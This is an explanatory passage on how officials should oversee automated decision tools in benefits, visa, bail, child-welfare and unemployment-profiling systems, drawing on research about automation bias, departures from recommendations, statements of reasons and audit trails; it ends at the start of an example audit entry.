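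If the official looks at the output second, they first read the data and the claimant's evidence and record a provisional view in a sentence or two. For Tully, this might be "February pay looks doubled; if so, average is 1,380 and she qualifies". The official then opens the score and its components, and either keeps the view or notes what changed it. The output can still reveal something the official missed, but it can't influence their first reading of the evidence. The recorded view also shows later whether the official had formed one before seeing the output.

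At three minutes a file, an official with forty files would spend two hours on provisional views. To reduce that time, an office could require them only for certain types of decision, for example on every hardship claim. This would be better than requiring them only when the system recommends refusal, because officials would soon infer the recommendation from the request.

Officials may also become attached to what they wrote first and ignore a good warning. An office can reduce this risk by making changes easy and not treating them as mistakes. For high-risk decisions, Niu also recommends that the software delay approval until the official has asked for more evidence, inspected the sources or written down a reason. That would be useful whichever order the office chose, provided that refusing Tully took as much effort as paying her.

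### Canada's visa triage

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) does not show officers any of the analysis from the system it uses to sort visitor visa applications from people abroad. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* explains that the system automatically approves the eligibility of routine applications. An officer then assesses admissibility, which covers matters such as security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. Routine cases include some people whom Canada had approved for a visit in the previous ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). The system sorts the remaining applications by complexity and sends them to officers.

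*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied the department's published impact assessment of this system. The assessment states that officers, not the system, make all refusals. It also states that officers will not know the rules for sorting or automatic approval, and will receive no information about the system's analysis. An officer who refuses a visa therefore can't be following a computed score, because officers aren't shown one.

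The system still has some influence under this arrangement, because the route a file takes is itself one of the system's outputs. Suppose officers used to see 100 applications and refuse 15. The system now approves the eligibility of 60 easy ones, and all 15 weak applications are among the 40 left for full assessment. The refusal rate among the files officers assess rises from 15% to 37.5%, although nobody has changed the standard. Officers who work only on those files may come to expect a refusal, and they can notice that the easy cases have gone without knowing the sorting rules.

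The department seems aware of this. IRCC says in its *Question Period Note*, a briefing prepared for parliamentary questions, that it trains officers to understand that the lack of an automated approval is not a recommendation to refuse. That is the right message, but giving the training doesn't show that it works. To test this, the department could send officers some routine applications for full assessment, without telling them which ones they were, and check how many they refused. IRCC already compares the results of a similar tool for visitor records with those of applications that receive a full human review.

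Earlier decisions also affect later ones through the sorting rules. If an approval in the last ten years helps someone onto the quick route, a person whom an officer wrongly refused nine years ago may miss that route today. The present officer can't correct for this without knowing the rule exists.

The harm from withholding information is clearest for the automatic approvals. Officers may revisit eligibility if they come across information that affects it, but an officer who doesn't know which facts the system relied on can't tell which ones nobody has checked. The officer also can't explain to an applicant why the application took the slower route. The current Brazilian court rules would not allow such withholding, because they give users access to the premises and method behind a result.

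Telling officers more would not be technically difficult, because the model is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions that a person can follow. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model. According to Das and colleagues, the reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept decision trees partly because they are easier to explain. At present, this mainly benefits the department's analysts and outside reviewers.

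Since 2018 the department has also used Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that presents visa files in condensed form. Immigration lawyers and advocates have complained that officers sometimes relied on these condensed views without reviewing the full application. The department replies that Chinook isn't AI and doesn't make decisions. But a condensed view, whether or not AI produced it, can leave out a bank statement, so hiding the triage analysis from officers is not enough on its own to keep their judgement independent.

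Withholding an output from the officer is easiest to defend when it decides only who handles a file and when, and the office has checked that this routing doesn't change the result. It is much harder to defend when the output settles part of the case, as automatic approval of eligibility does. In that case, the officer should see the rule and the facts behind the output before making the final decision. The officer could record a provisional view before seeing them, to keep most of the independence that Canada wants.

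Permanently hiding the fraud score would do no harm in Tully's case. But another claimant's score of 71 might be due to forged payslips, which can look ordinary to an official who doesn't know that the employer closed two years ago. If the official sees the score and its components after forming a provisional view but before payment, they can still call the employer.

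## Judging when a departure is likely to improve the decision

An official who forms a provisional view before looking at the score will sometimes find that the two disagree. The law may leave the official free to choose between them, but the official could be wrong. Researchers have studied people in this position for about thirty years, and their results give some guidance on when to depart from the score.

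### Whether people follow computed advice too readily

Research on automation bias began with airline crews. Kazim and Tomlinson describe two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert, as when an official pays a claim because the system didn't flag its forged payslips. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong advice, as when an official refuses Joan Tully because the system recommends it. A 2012 review of 74 papers found automation bias in many fields, but until recently there was little evidence from public administration.

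Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands between February 2020 and February 2021, with 2,854 participants in all. The participants imagined sitting on a school board and deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a number predicting how well the teacher would perform. Some learned that an algorithm had produced the number, and others that a person had.

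Kazim and Tomlinson report that people in the three experiments did not follow the number more often when they thought it came from an algorithm, although people with automation bias would have. In the third experiment, the participants were civil servants, and they followed the algorithm less often than the human expert. The researchers think the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had recently received heavy news coverage, had made them wary.

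The second experiment also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which the researchers call *selective adherence*. In one group all the teachers had traditionally Dutch names. In the other, the teacher with the lowest prediction had a traditionally Moroccan name, and participants were significantly more likely to act on that prediction.

These experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, a comparison that would not reveal whether participants followed both too readily. The decisions were also hypothetical. Kazim and Tomlinson add that automation bias may still appear among officials who have used a system for years without scandal.

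*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) reports another Dutch experiment, in which police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The paper contrasts automation bias with confirmation bias, the tendency to stick with a conclusion one already prefers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the advice had no effect on their trust. Such officers might well reject a faulty recommendation, but they would also reject a sound one that contradicted a prejudice.

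Benefits officials therefore also need to check the outputs they agree with. An official who already suspects Tully of hiding income will find a fraud score of 71 convincing, and may never look at the components that would show why it is so high.

Kazim and Tomlinson report that people tend to trust an automated aid at first, but may distrust even a reliable one after seeing it make mistakes. Explaining why the mistakes happen restores their trust, sometimes more than the aid deserves. Workload also matters, because people with too much to do may rely on a system they don't trust, and people with too little to do may stop paying attention. The official with forty files may therefore rely on the fraud score even if she thinks it is nonsense.

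### How a recommendation changes the decision

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the conditions under which the defendant may leave jail before trial. One common condition is money bail, which the defendant has to pay or find someone to guarantee. In 2011, Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment in these decisions, according to The Intercept (2020).

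*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Kentucky's judges already had access to a computed risk level for each defendant. From June 2011, if the level was low or moderate, they also received a recommendation not to set money bail. The state did not change how it calculated risk, so the recommendation contained no new information about the defendant.

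Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, with high-risk cases, which didn't. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% in the low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of this rise may have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the reform made them mandatory. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases and, after adjusting for the remaining cases, estimated the effect of the recommendation alone at 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off.

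The effect also appeared where the risk level could hardly have given a judge any useful information. Among people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors, the share of decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright argues that a recommendation reduces the judge's share of the blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature that introduced it. The results fit this theory, although court records can't show what the judges were thinking.

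Officials in Tully's office could feel the same pressure. They will have to explain themselves if they pay her against a recommendation to refuse and she turns out to be a fraud, but if they refuse her and she loses her home, they can say that they followed the system. Removing the word "refuse" from the screen could therefore change an official's decision on the same facts.

Two other American studies offer similar evidence. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual habits soon afterwards, and the rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed. David Hausman studied officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Albright reports that the agency's release rate halved after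 its software stopped recommending release. The agency changed the predictions at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the change in recommendations.

Kentucky's judges still departed often. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* calculates that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by 4. This is compatible with Albright's larger effect because Albright measured whether judges set money bail, and many defendants given money bail pay it and are released.

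Departures from the recommendation were more common for Black defendants than for white defendants. In the 2024 version of the paper, which covers about 142,000 cases, Albright found that the recommendation raised decisions without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had received similar treatment before the reform, but afterwards there was a gap of about 10 points between them, even though they all had the same recommendation.

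An early version of the study, which Kazim and Tomlinson summarise, found some tendency for individual judges to override the recommendation more often for Black defendants. But in the 2024 version, most of the gap came from differences between judges. Those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. Albright couldn't establish why, and the pattern was no longer statistically significant after accounting for whether a county was rural. A similar gap could arise in an office with several branches, without any official being prejudiced, if the branch in the poorest district ignored recommendations to pay and the others followed them.

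### Child-welfare workers and a corrupted score

These studies show how often people depart and for whom, but not whether they depart in the right cases. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to find out.

The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and call workers decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016, the county's software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, computed from administrative records such as earlier contact with child welfare services. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home scores 18 or more, a worker who doesn't want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

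De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the software calculated some scores from false inputs because some database queries returned zero instead of the real figures. They later recalculated each score from corrected data and compared it with the one the worker had seen.

The workers changed their decisions when the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The tool did not significantly widen or narrow racial and economic disparities.

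The workers could do this because they had heard the call and could open the family's records themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes their success partly to their access to the records, which let them see the correct history when the software had miscalculated it. An experienced worker would have had good reason to doubt a score of 4 for a family with three earlier investigations.

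Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study is weaker evidence of how workers would cope with a badly broken system. The recalculated score is only a better prediction and doesn't show which children were in danger. A false zero is also easier to notice than, say, a factor the designers weighted too heavily.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe an earlier study of sentencing in Maryland, where people had miscalculated some of the recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly low and to discount those that were mistakenly high. The judges may have noticed some mistakes, but they didn't catch them equally in both directions. Similarly, a benefits official might query every suspiciously low income figure but never a suspiciously high one.

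### Judges whose departures made the results worse

The strongest evidence against departures comes from bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of a new arrest, then recommended release or detention. Judges departed from 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

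A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court, even if that judge is no worse at judging risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them later miss court or are arrested again. If the judge had instead released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores from the algorithm, 14 would have done so, two fewer for the same number of releases.

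Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers extrapolated from the results for those defendants, which show roughly how the whole group would have behaved.

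On average, judges' departures raised the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. At the city's release rate of 83%, that is about 20 more people for every 1,000 defendants. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by choosing their departures at random. Angelova and colleagues also give the 90% figure in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

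The better judges were hard to recognise. Their experience and political affiliations were similar to those of the other judges, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. They departed about as often, for defendants with similar scores, so an auditor could not have identified them from departure rates alone.

The difference seems to have come from how judges used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, the weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predicted little, and too little to the warnings that court staff had written in the file.

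The weaker judges also overreacted to events in other cases. After hearing that a released defendant had been involved in a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk people, but the extra detentions had no detectable effect on the rate of missed court dates and new arrests.

The study's estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to say which judges belonged to the best 10%. A new arrest also doesn't prove that someone committed an offence, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. The judges had little chance to learn anything new, because they generally decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing usually took less than five minutes, with no questions to the defendant. An official who phones Tully's school has a much better chance to learn something new.

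### The case for following the system

A benefits manager could use this evidence to argue that officials should almost never depart. Most judges' departures reduced accuracy, and Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other professions. In one study, managers who often overrode test-based hiring recommendations ended up with worse recruits. In another, most doctors' departures from guidelines for a heart condition had no measurable justification.

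Giving people a better tool doesn't necessarily solve this. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise research, including experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen on risk scores, in which people shown a computed prediction could improve on their own judgement but still did worse than the prediction alone. People could also use the prediction in ways that widened racial disparities. Departures can therefore make a system more biased. They may also give claimants with the same facts different results, which the law on consistency gives an office good reason to avoid.

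The argument becomes stronger as systems improve. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. An official corrects 50 of the wrong ones but mistakenly overturns 30 of the 900 right ones, so the total number of errors falls from 100 to 80.

Now suppose the supplier improves the system so that only 20 recommendations are wrong. If the official works in the same way, she catches 10 of the 20 errors. But she still overturns one right recommendation in 30, or about 33 out of 980. Her review therefore raises the number of wrong decisions from 20 to about 43.

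| | Older system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 |
| Errors that the official corrects | 50 | 10 |
| Errors that the official adds | 30 | 33 |
| Errors after review | 80 | 43 |
| Effect of the review | 20 fewer errors | 23 more errors |

With the improved system, the official helps only if she wrongly overturns fewer than 10 of the 980 correct recommendations, or about 1%. Few people are that reliable when they act on impressions. In a decision with two possible outcomes, departures improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right, which becomes harder as the system makes fewer errors.

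Automated systems have become much better at reading documents and applying written rules, so an official should expect fewer mistakes in those tasks than a few years ago. Predictions of what a person will do are harder to improve, because better software can't remove all of the uncertainty. Angelova and colleagues found that the bail algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city, which just added up points, predicted about as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

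### What the averages leave out

The official in that calculation departs from recommendations at a fixed rate, as someone relying on a general feeling might. She could instead depart only after confirming an error with the employer or another source. She might then catch only 6 of the 20 errors, because many errors can't be confirmed this way. But if she wrongly overturned only one right recommendation, the total number of errors would fall from 20 to 15. Officials therefore need better reasons to depart from a better system, but the office can benefit from that system without forbidding departures.

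An average also combines very different departures. In the bail study, it combined the best 10% of judges with everyone else. In a benefits office, it would combine correcting Tully's doubled pay with refusing a claimant because they sounded evasive on the phone. A low average across both is no reason to leave the doubled pay in her file.

Officials may also have information that the system lacks, as the call workers in Allegheny County did. Research on other experts offers some evidence that such information helps. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment in which computed predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient.

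The objection also holds only if an accurate prediction is the same as a correct decision. In the bail study this was a reasonable assumption, because the law required judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. Angelova and colleagues warn that their method is hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims and an algorithm often predicts only some of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a similar point about child welfare. A worker may trust the score and still decide against an investigation because another team visited the family last week.

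Most of the rent supplement decision requires no prediction. The income test depends on what Tully earned between December and February, which her payslips show. Suppose 95% of applicants with a computed average of 1,840 really do earn too much. The system would be right to treat most of them as over the limit, but Tully would still be entitled to the supplement, because her eligibility depends on what the school paid her and not on what other applicants earn.

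The manager has a better argument under the hardship power, because the official has to judge whether Peter Osei would probably lose his home. If the office had a tool that predicted evictions and had tested it properly on tenants like him, the tool would probably be more accurate than most officials. An official who had only a hunch that his landlord was bluffing should then be slow to depart from the tool's prediction. But the official would still have to decide whether a predicted 70% chance of eviction justified a payment.

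The arithmetic also treats all errors as equal. An official who wrongly pays a tenant may lose the office a month's supplement, some of which it can recover, but one who wrongly refuses a tenant may leave that person without a home. An office could reasonably accept several wrong payments to prevent one such refusal, as long as it sets that balance in a policy for everyone. If each official sets a different balance, a tenant's chances will depend on who handles the case, as defendants' chances in Kentucky depended on which judge heard theirs.

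### Good grounds for departing

An official who disagrees with an output can begin by trying to complete the sentence "I know something that the system did not take into account, namely...". If they cannot complete it, the evidence favours following the system, at least on a question of prediction. If they can, they should check whether the information is true and whether it would change the result.

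The best ground for a departure is an input the official has confirmed to be wrong. Departing on this ground resembles what the workers in Allegheny County did, and it doesn't require the official to predict anything better than the software. Once the school has confirmed the duplicate payment, the official can correct Tully's average with arithmetic. An earlier output can be wrong in the same way, like the flag about her brother that should have disappeared two years ago.

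An official may also have relevant information that the system never received, such as the landlord's letter. This ground for departure needs more care, because the weaker judges in the bail study also had information that the algorithm lacked, and used it badly. The official should be able to explain why the information matters under the rule, and should look for support outside the claimant's account where practical. A call to the landlord would help show whether he intends to evict.

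Sometimes all the facts are right but the system has applied the wrong rule, or answered a different question from the one in the statute. That happened when it counted Osei's reimbursed train fares as income, which is unlawful however accurate the system's predictions are. The official should also report the mistake, because it will affect every other claimant with reimbursed fares.

A claimant may also be unlike the people in a tool's training data. Suppose the designers trained the office's eviction tool only on tenants with formal leases, and Osei is a lodger whose landlord can put him out without notice. The training data don't show how often that happens, so the official knows that the prediction is unreliable, but not whether it is too high or too low. The sensible response is to set the prediction aside and collect better evidence about Osei, without assuming that the opposite prediction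 is right.

Finally, the law may require the official to make a choice that the output can't settle, such as whether to use the hardship power. An official who pays under that power after the system has recommended refusal isn't claiming to predict better than the system.

### Grounds that the evidence does not support

Long experience and a strong feeling are not enough to justify a departure. The judges in the bail study were experienced too, and the better ones had no more experience than the others. A feeling can still be a reason to check something. An official who thinks a payslip "looks wrong" should call the employer, and follow the output if the employer confirms the figures.

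A fact that the system has already counted is also a poor reason to depart. If the fraud score includes points for irregular earnings, an official who becomes more suspicious of a shift worker because his pay varies is counting the same fact twice. The judges made a related mistake when they gave too much weight to a visible detail, an address outside the state.

Recent cases can also mislead officials. If a newspaper reports a fraud ring in one part of the city, officials may begin to refuse honest applicants who live there. They should check whether something other than an applicant's address connects them to the fraud, such as the same bank account or the same false employer.

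A claimant's nationality, accent or manner is an especially bad ground for departing from an output, and an official may not notice that it has influenced her. The Dutch experiment with teachers suggests a simple check: imagining the same file with a different name on it. If the official would then decide differently, she should go back to the evidence. Because stereotypes also affect which advice people accept, she should make the same check when she agrees with an unfavourable score.

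One mistake by a system doesn't justify rejecting everything it produces. The duplicate payroll file is a reason to check other employers that use the same payroll office, but it gives the official almost no reason to doubt the system's address for a claimant in another town. She needs to know why the error happened to judge what else to doubt.

Fear of blame is also a poor reason to follow an output or depart from one. Nor should an official depart a few times a week just to prove that she is paying attention. The better and weaker judges in the bail study departed at similar rates, so a target for departures would not have made the weaker ones more accurate.

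## Making the departure and giving reasons

An official with a good ground for departing still has to make a decision that other people can follow and check. Peter Osei's claim is a useful example because it calls for judgement as well as arithmetic. If the disputed 90 was overtime, the system's result is correct, he fails the income test, and only the hardship power can help him.

### From doubt to decision

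1. Identify the difference. The official writes one sentence on what the system assumed and how this case differs, such as "The system applied only the income test, but Mr Osei has to leave his room by 30 April."
2. Test it against the file. The official looks for evidence that would prove her wrong, such as an earlier letter in which the same landlord threatened eviction and then did nothing. She also checks that the difference would change the result. If she corrects an average from 1,900 to 1,700, the claimant is still over the limit.
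3. Hear the person, if the departure would leave them worse off than the output would.
4. Decide. The official records the new outcome and cancels whatever the system prepared for the old one, including the draft refusal letter. If the software accepts only the recommended outcome, she needs a manual route, and the office should have told her about it in advance.
5. Write the reasons the same day, while she remembers what persuaded her.
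6. Report any fault that may affect other cases. The guidance that demands a formal eviction notice will trip up every lodger, so whoever maintains it needs the case number and a description of the problem. Osei shouldn't have to wait for his money until they fix it.

The hearing is easy to skip when the evidence looks conclusive. Suppose the system recommends paying Marta Lind, another invented claimant, but the official finds that the company named on her payslips closed two years ago. Lind may have forged them. Before deciding, the official writes to tell her that the company has closed, asks who has paid her since December, and warns that the office may refuse the claim. Lind replies that a new owner took over the business and kept the old payslip template. Her bank statements show the new owner's name next to each payment, so the official follows the recommendation. If the official had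 refused the claim without asking, Lind would have had to appeal to explain this.

### Two statements of reasons

An official who decides to pay Osei could write this:

> The system recommended refusal. I have considered all the circumstances, and I am satisfied that Mr Osei's situation is exceptional and that an award is appropriate.

It may all be true, but it would fit any other claimant just as well. Osei can't tell which of his documents mattered, and the official who gets the next lodger's claim can't tell whether to treat it the same way. A better statement takes a few minutes longer:

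> Mr Osei's pay averaged 1,520 over the three months, so he does not meet the income test. I have considered the hardship power, which the system does not assess. He owes two months' rent. His landlord wrote on 28 March that he must leave by 30 April, and confirmed this to me by phone on 3 April. Our guidance requires a formal eviction notice. Mr Osei is a lodger and his landlord does not have to serve one, so I have accepted the letter instead. His rent is high for his income, which counts against an award. But he starts a better-paid job in May, and his landlord will let him stay if we pay for April. I therefore award the supplement for April.

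Because the official accepts the income figure, nobody will mistake the award for a correction of Osei's pay. A colleague can apply the same reasoning to another lodger, and an auditor can ring the landlord. The official also mentions the high rent. Omitting it would have made the case look stronger, but a reader would have wondered whether she had noticed it.

A correction of fact needs much less. For Joan Tully, it would be enough to write that the school sent its February payroll file twice, that its payroll office confirmed the true figure of 1,380 by phone, and that her average is therefore 1,380.

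The same standard should apply when the official agrees with the system. Writing "The system has calculated that you are not eligible" explains a decision to refuse Osei no better than writing "exceptional" explains a decision to pay him.

### The Home Office's recommendation tool

An office can give officials full authority to depart and still make them reluctant to use it. UK immigration enforcement staff use Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that applies fixed rules to case records and recommends which case to act on next. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation.

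Privacy International, a campaigning organisation, obtained parts of the tool's user guides and training materials after a year of freedom of information requests. *Automating the hostile environment* (Privacy International, 2024) reports that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one.

In a dispute over passages it had blacked out, the Home Office said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject one when the action isn't appropriate, according to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024). It added that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect an irregular migrant. Accepting a recommendation also takes some work, because it has no effect until staff enter the action in a separate casework system.

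The ICO accepted this description and let the Home Office withhold the remaining passages. But it was ruling on whether the department could keep the text secret, so its acceptance is weak evidence of how officials behave.

The Home Office's answers are compatible with what Privacy International found in the guides. An office with no target for rejections can still expect each official to finish a certain number of cases a day, and every explanation uses up some of the time available for them. Privacy International suggests that "punishing targets" and backlogs lead officials to rubber-stamp recommendations. It infers this from the tool's design and offers no testimony from staff.

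The two sides also disagree about what the tool is for. The Home Office told the regulator that IPIC only helps caseworkers prioritise, and doesn't recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International found that the training materials refer to deportations, bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit stay there. In August 2025 it complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool (Privacy International, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, 2025).

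The Home Office could have a good reason to ask officials to explain rejections, because the explanations can reveal a faulty rule. But acceptance may start enforcement action against someone, and if the guides work as Privacy International describes, the official can accept without explaining why.

### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

Figures from Poland show how often staff departed from an automated result. From 2014 to 2019, Polish public employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) describes the system. The software scored the answers to 24 questions, taking eight answers from existing records. Staff known as client counsellors entered the rest after an interview. HIIG, a German research institute, reports that 2% of people were placed in the first profile, 65% in the second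 and 33% in the third.

People in the third profile could not use the regular employment programmes, and most were offered no support. They had no right to appeal against the profile. Their best hope was that a counsellor would change it, which the software allowed.

Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, according to labour ministry data cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018). In the same data, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so the option was widely known.

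The two researchers say counsellors were reluctant to change a profile partly because they had to type a justification, which took time and might attract the ministry's scrutiny. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that the counsellor "should remember that all the changes of profiles are registered in the system".

Counsellors had very little time, and a careful justification could easily have taken longer than the interview. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. One understaffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day, at about seven minutes each. Nationally, the average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask.

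Money may have added to the pressure. Employment offices with better results received extra funds, which they could share among staff as bonuses, and staff tended to give programme places to people likely to find work anyway. This funding didn't penalise counsellors for changing a profile, but it gave them little reason to spend ten minutes on someone with poor prospects.

The ministry's handbook did suggest a ground for departing, though a bad one. Counsellors could change a profile when they sensed that a person's attitude didn't match their answers. The training materials presented unemployed people as likely to lie to get services, and this instruction encouraged counsellors to act on a person's manner.

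Counsellors still used their own judgement, much of it in deciding which answers to enter. One experienced counsellor told the researchers she had to "steer" the conversation when asking what people would do to improve their chances of work. Another question, about obstacles to finding work, had 22 answers, none of which was homelessness. For a homeless person, one counsellor chose "too much competition" if the problem was having no address, or a lack of job-seeking and self-presentation skills if it was hygiene. Some counsellors made sure homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score.

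None of this steering counted as a change of profile, so counsellors didn't have to justify it. The person couldn't see or correct the answer the counsellor had ticked. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), the same researchers found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it. An office should expect staff to hide their departures if making them openly takes more effort.

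Counsellors changed few profiles, but probably not because the rest were right. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied the psychometric model behind the score. In an official evaluation reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court, mainly objecting that parliament should have specified in law what data the tool could use. The government later decided to scrap the system.

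Most earlier research on oversight looked for the cause in the limits of human attention. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies four kinds of influence on how staff oversaw the Polish system: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The cause affects which remedy would work, because a course on automation bias would not have given a counsellor more than 20 seconds for each question.

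### Who has to give reasons

A rule that officials must give reasons only when they depart takes little work to follow overall, and it gives the office useful information about the system's faults. But it also makes agreement the easier choice on every file. An official with nine minutes for each file can't spend ten explaining a departure without falling behind.

Suppose an office decides 400 claims and refuses 100 of them. Officials depart from the output in 12 cases, paying the claimant in eight and refusing the claim in four. A statement of reasons takes ten minutes.

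| Decisions that need written reasons | Statements | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Departures only | 12 | 2 hours |
| All refusals and all departures | 108 | 18 hours |
| All decisions | 400 | 67 hours |

Requiring reasons for all 400 decisions would make agreeing as much work as departing. But it would take 67 hours, mostly to explain payments that nobody disputes, and officials would soon start pasting in the same paragraph.

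The middle option is usually the best. A benefits office normally has to explain its refusals anyway, so the only extra work is writing statements for the eight claimants whom officials paid against the recommendation, which takes 80 minutes in total. An official who is unsure whether to pay Osei then spends ten minutes writing reasons either way, so she saves no time by following the recommendation.

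This option makes it easier to accept a recommendation to pay than to depart from it, so some officials will let a doubtful payslip through. The office can limit the loss by checking a sample of payments, which is better than making officials justify every payment.

### Reason codes or free text

A *reason code* is a standard category that the official picks from a list, such as "input data wrong" or "relevant information not in the system". Picking one takes seconds, so it hardly discourages departures, and the office can count the codes to find recurring faults.

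Codes can also produce a false record, as the Polish list of obstacles did when a counsellor entered homelessness as "too much competition". An official under pressure will choose the nearest code or the first one. The office would then count the wrong problem, and the claimant would receive a false reason.

Free text can describe an unusual case accurately, but it takes longer to write and is harder to count. Officials who write slowly, or who worry about how a manager will read their words, may decide a departure isn't worth the trouble. A code followed by two or three sentences is a reasonable compromise for most departures. The list of codes needs an "other" option, and the office should add a new code when the same explanation keeps appearing under it.

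The wording on the screen also matters and is very easy to revise. Poland's software warned counsellors specifically about making changes. An office that records every decision can tell officials so on every file, whether or not they agree with the output.

### Supervisor approval

Requiring a supervisor to approve each departure should stop some bad ones, and the bail research suggests there may be many. It can also protect an official from blame, because two people have agreed to the decision. But the claimant waits longer, the supervisor spends time on the file, and an official who expects an argument may not request approval.

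Requiring approval doesn't always stop staff from making good departures. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. The Polish counsellors, according to the researchers, didn't need permission and only had to write a justification that the ministry might read, but they seldom changed a profile. The two offices differed in many other ways, including how much time and information staff had, so the comparison can't show which rule discourages departures more.

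A supervisor who sees only departures will also miss the cases where an official wrongly agreed with the system. If the supervisor routinely refuses permission to depart, the official no longer has real authority to change the result, and the ICO's draft criteria for meaningful human involvement include that authority.

An office could let officials correct confirmed errors of fact without approval, since a supervisor would add little to the school's statement of Tully's pay. It could require approval only for departures that rest on a prediction about the claimant or leave the claimant worse off. In those cases, the supervisor should read the evidence before seeing the official's conclusion, and should have to give written reasons for refusing approval.

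## Building an audit trail that a reviewer can use

An official's reasons explain a decision as the official understood it that day. If Joan Tully's claim reaches a tribunal a year later, the tribunal may also want to know which pay figures the system used, which version of the fraud model scored her, and whether anyone opened her landlord's letter. By then the tax authority will probably have corrected its records, the supplier will have updated the software, and the official may have left, so the office can answer only from what it recorded at the time.

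### What to record about a decision

The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests that an audit trail should start with the legal authority for the decision and the person who holds it. Its checklist then includes who created, changed and viewed each document, what they changed, and who made the final decision, with a date and time for each.

The office needs its own copy of each input value, because a link to the tax authority's database will show the current figure, which may differ from the one used in the decision. It should store the source and dates with the value, and list anything the claimant sent that the system didn't use. The software and the rules need separate version numbers, since the office may change the income limit without changing the program. The record should also include every intermediate output and the inputs used to produce it.

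An office can easily forget to record what the screen displayed. An official who saw only "71, high risk" knew much less than one who also saw that 25 of the points came from a closed matter. If the office stores the displayed values along with the version of the screen layout, it can rebuild the screen later without saving a screenshot. The audit trail also needs a separate field for the documents the official opened, because the screen may have listed a letter that the official never opened.

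A complete entry for Tully's claim might look like this:

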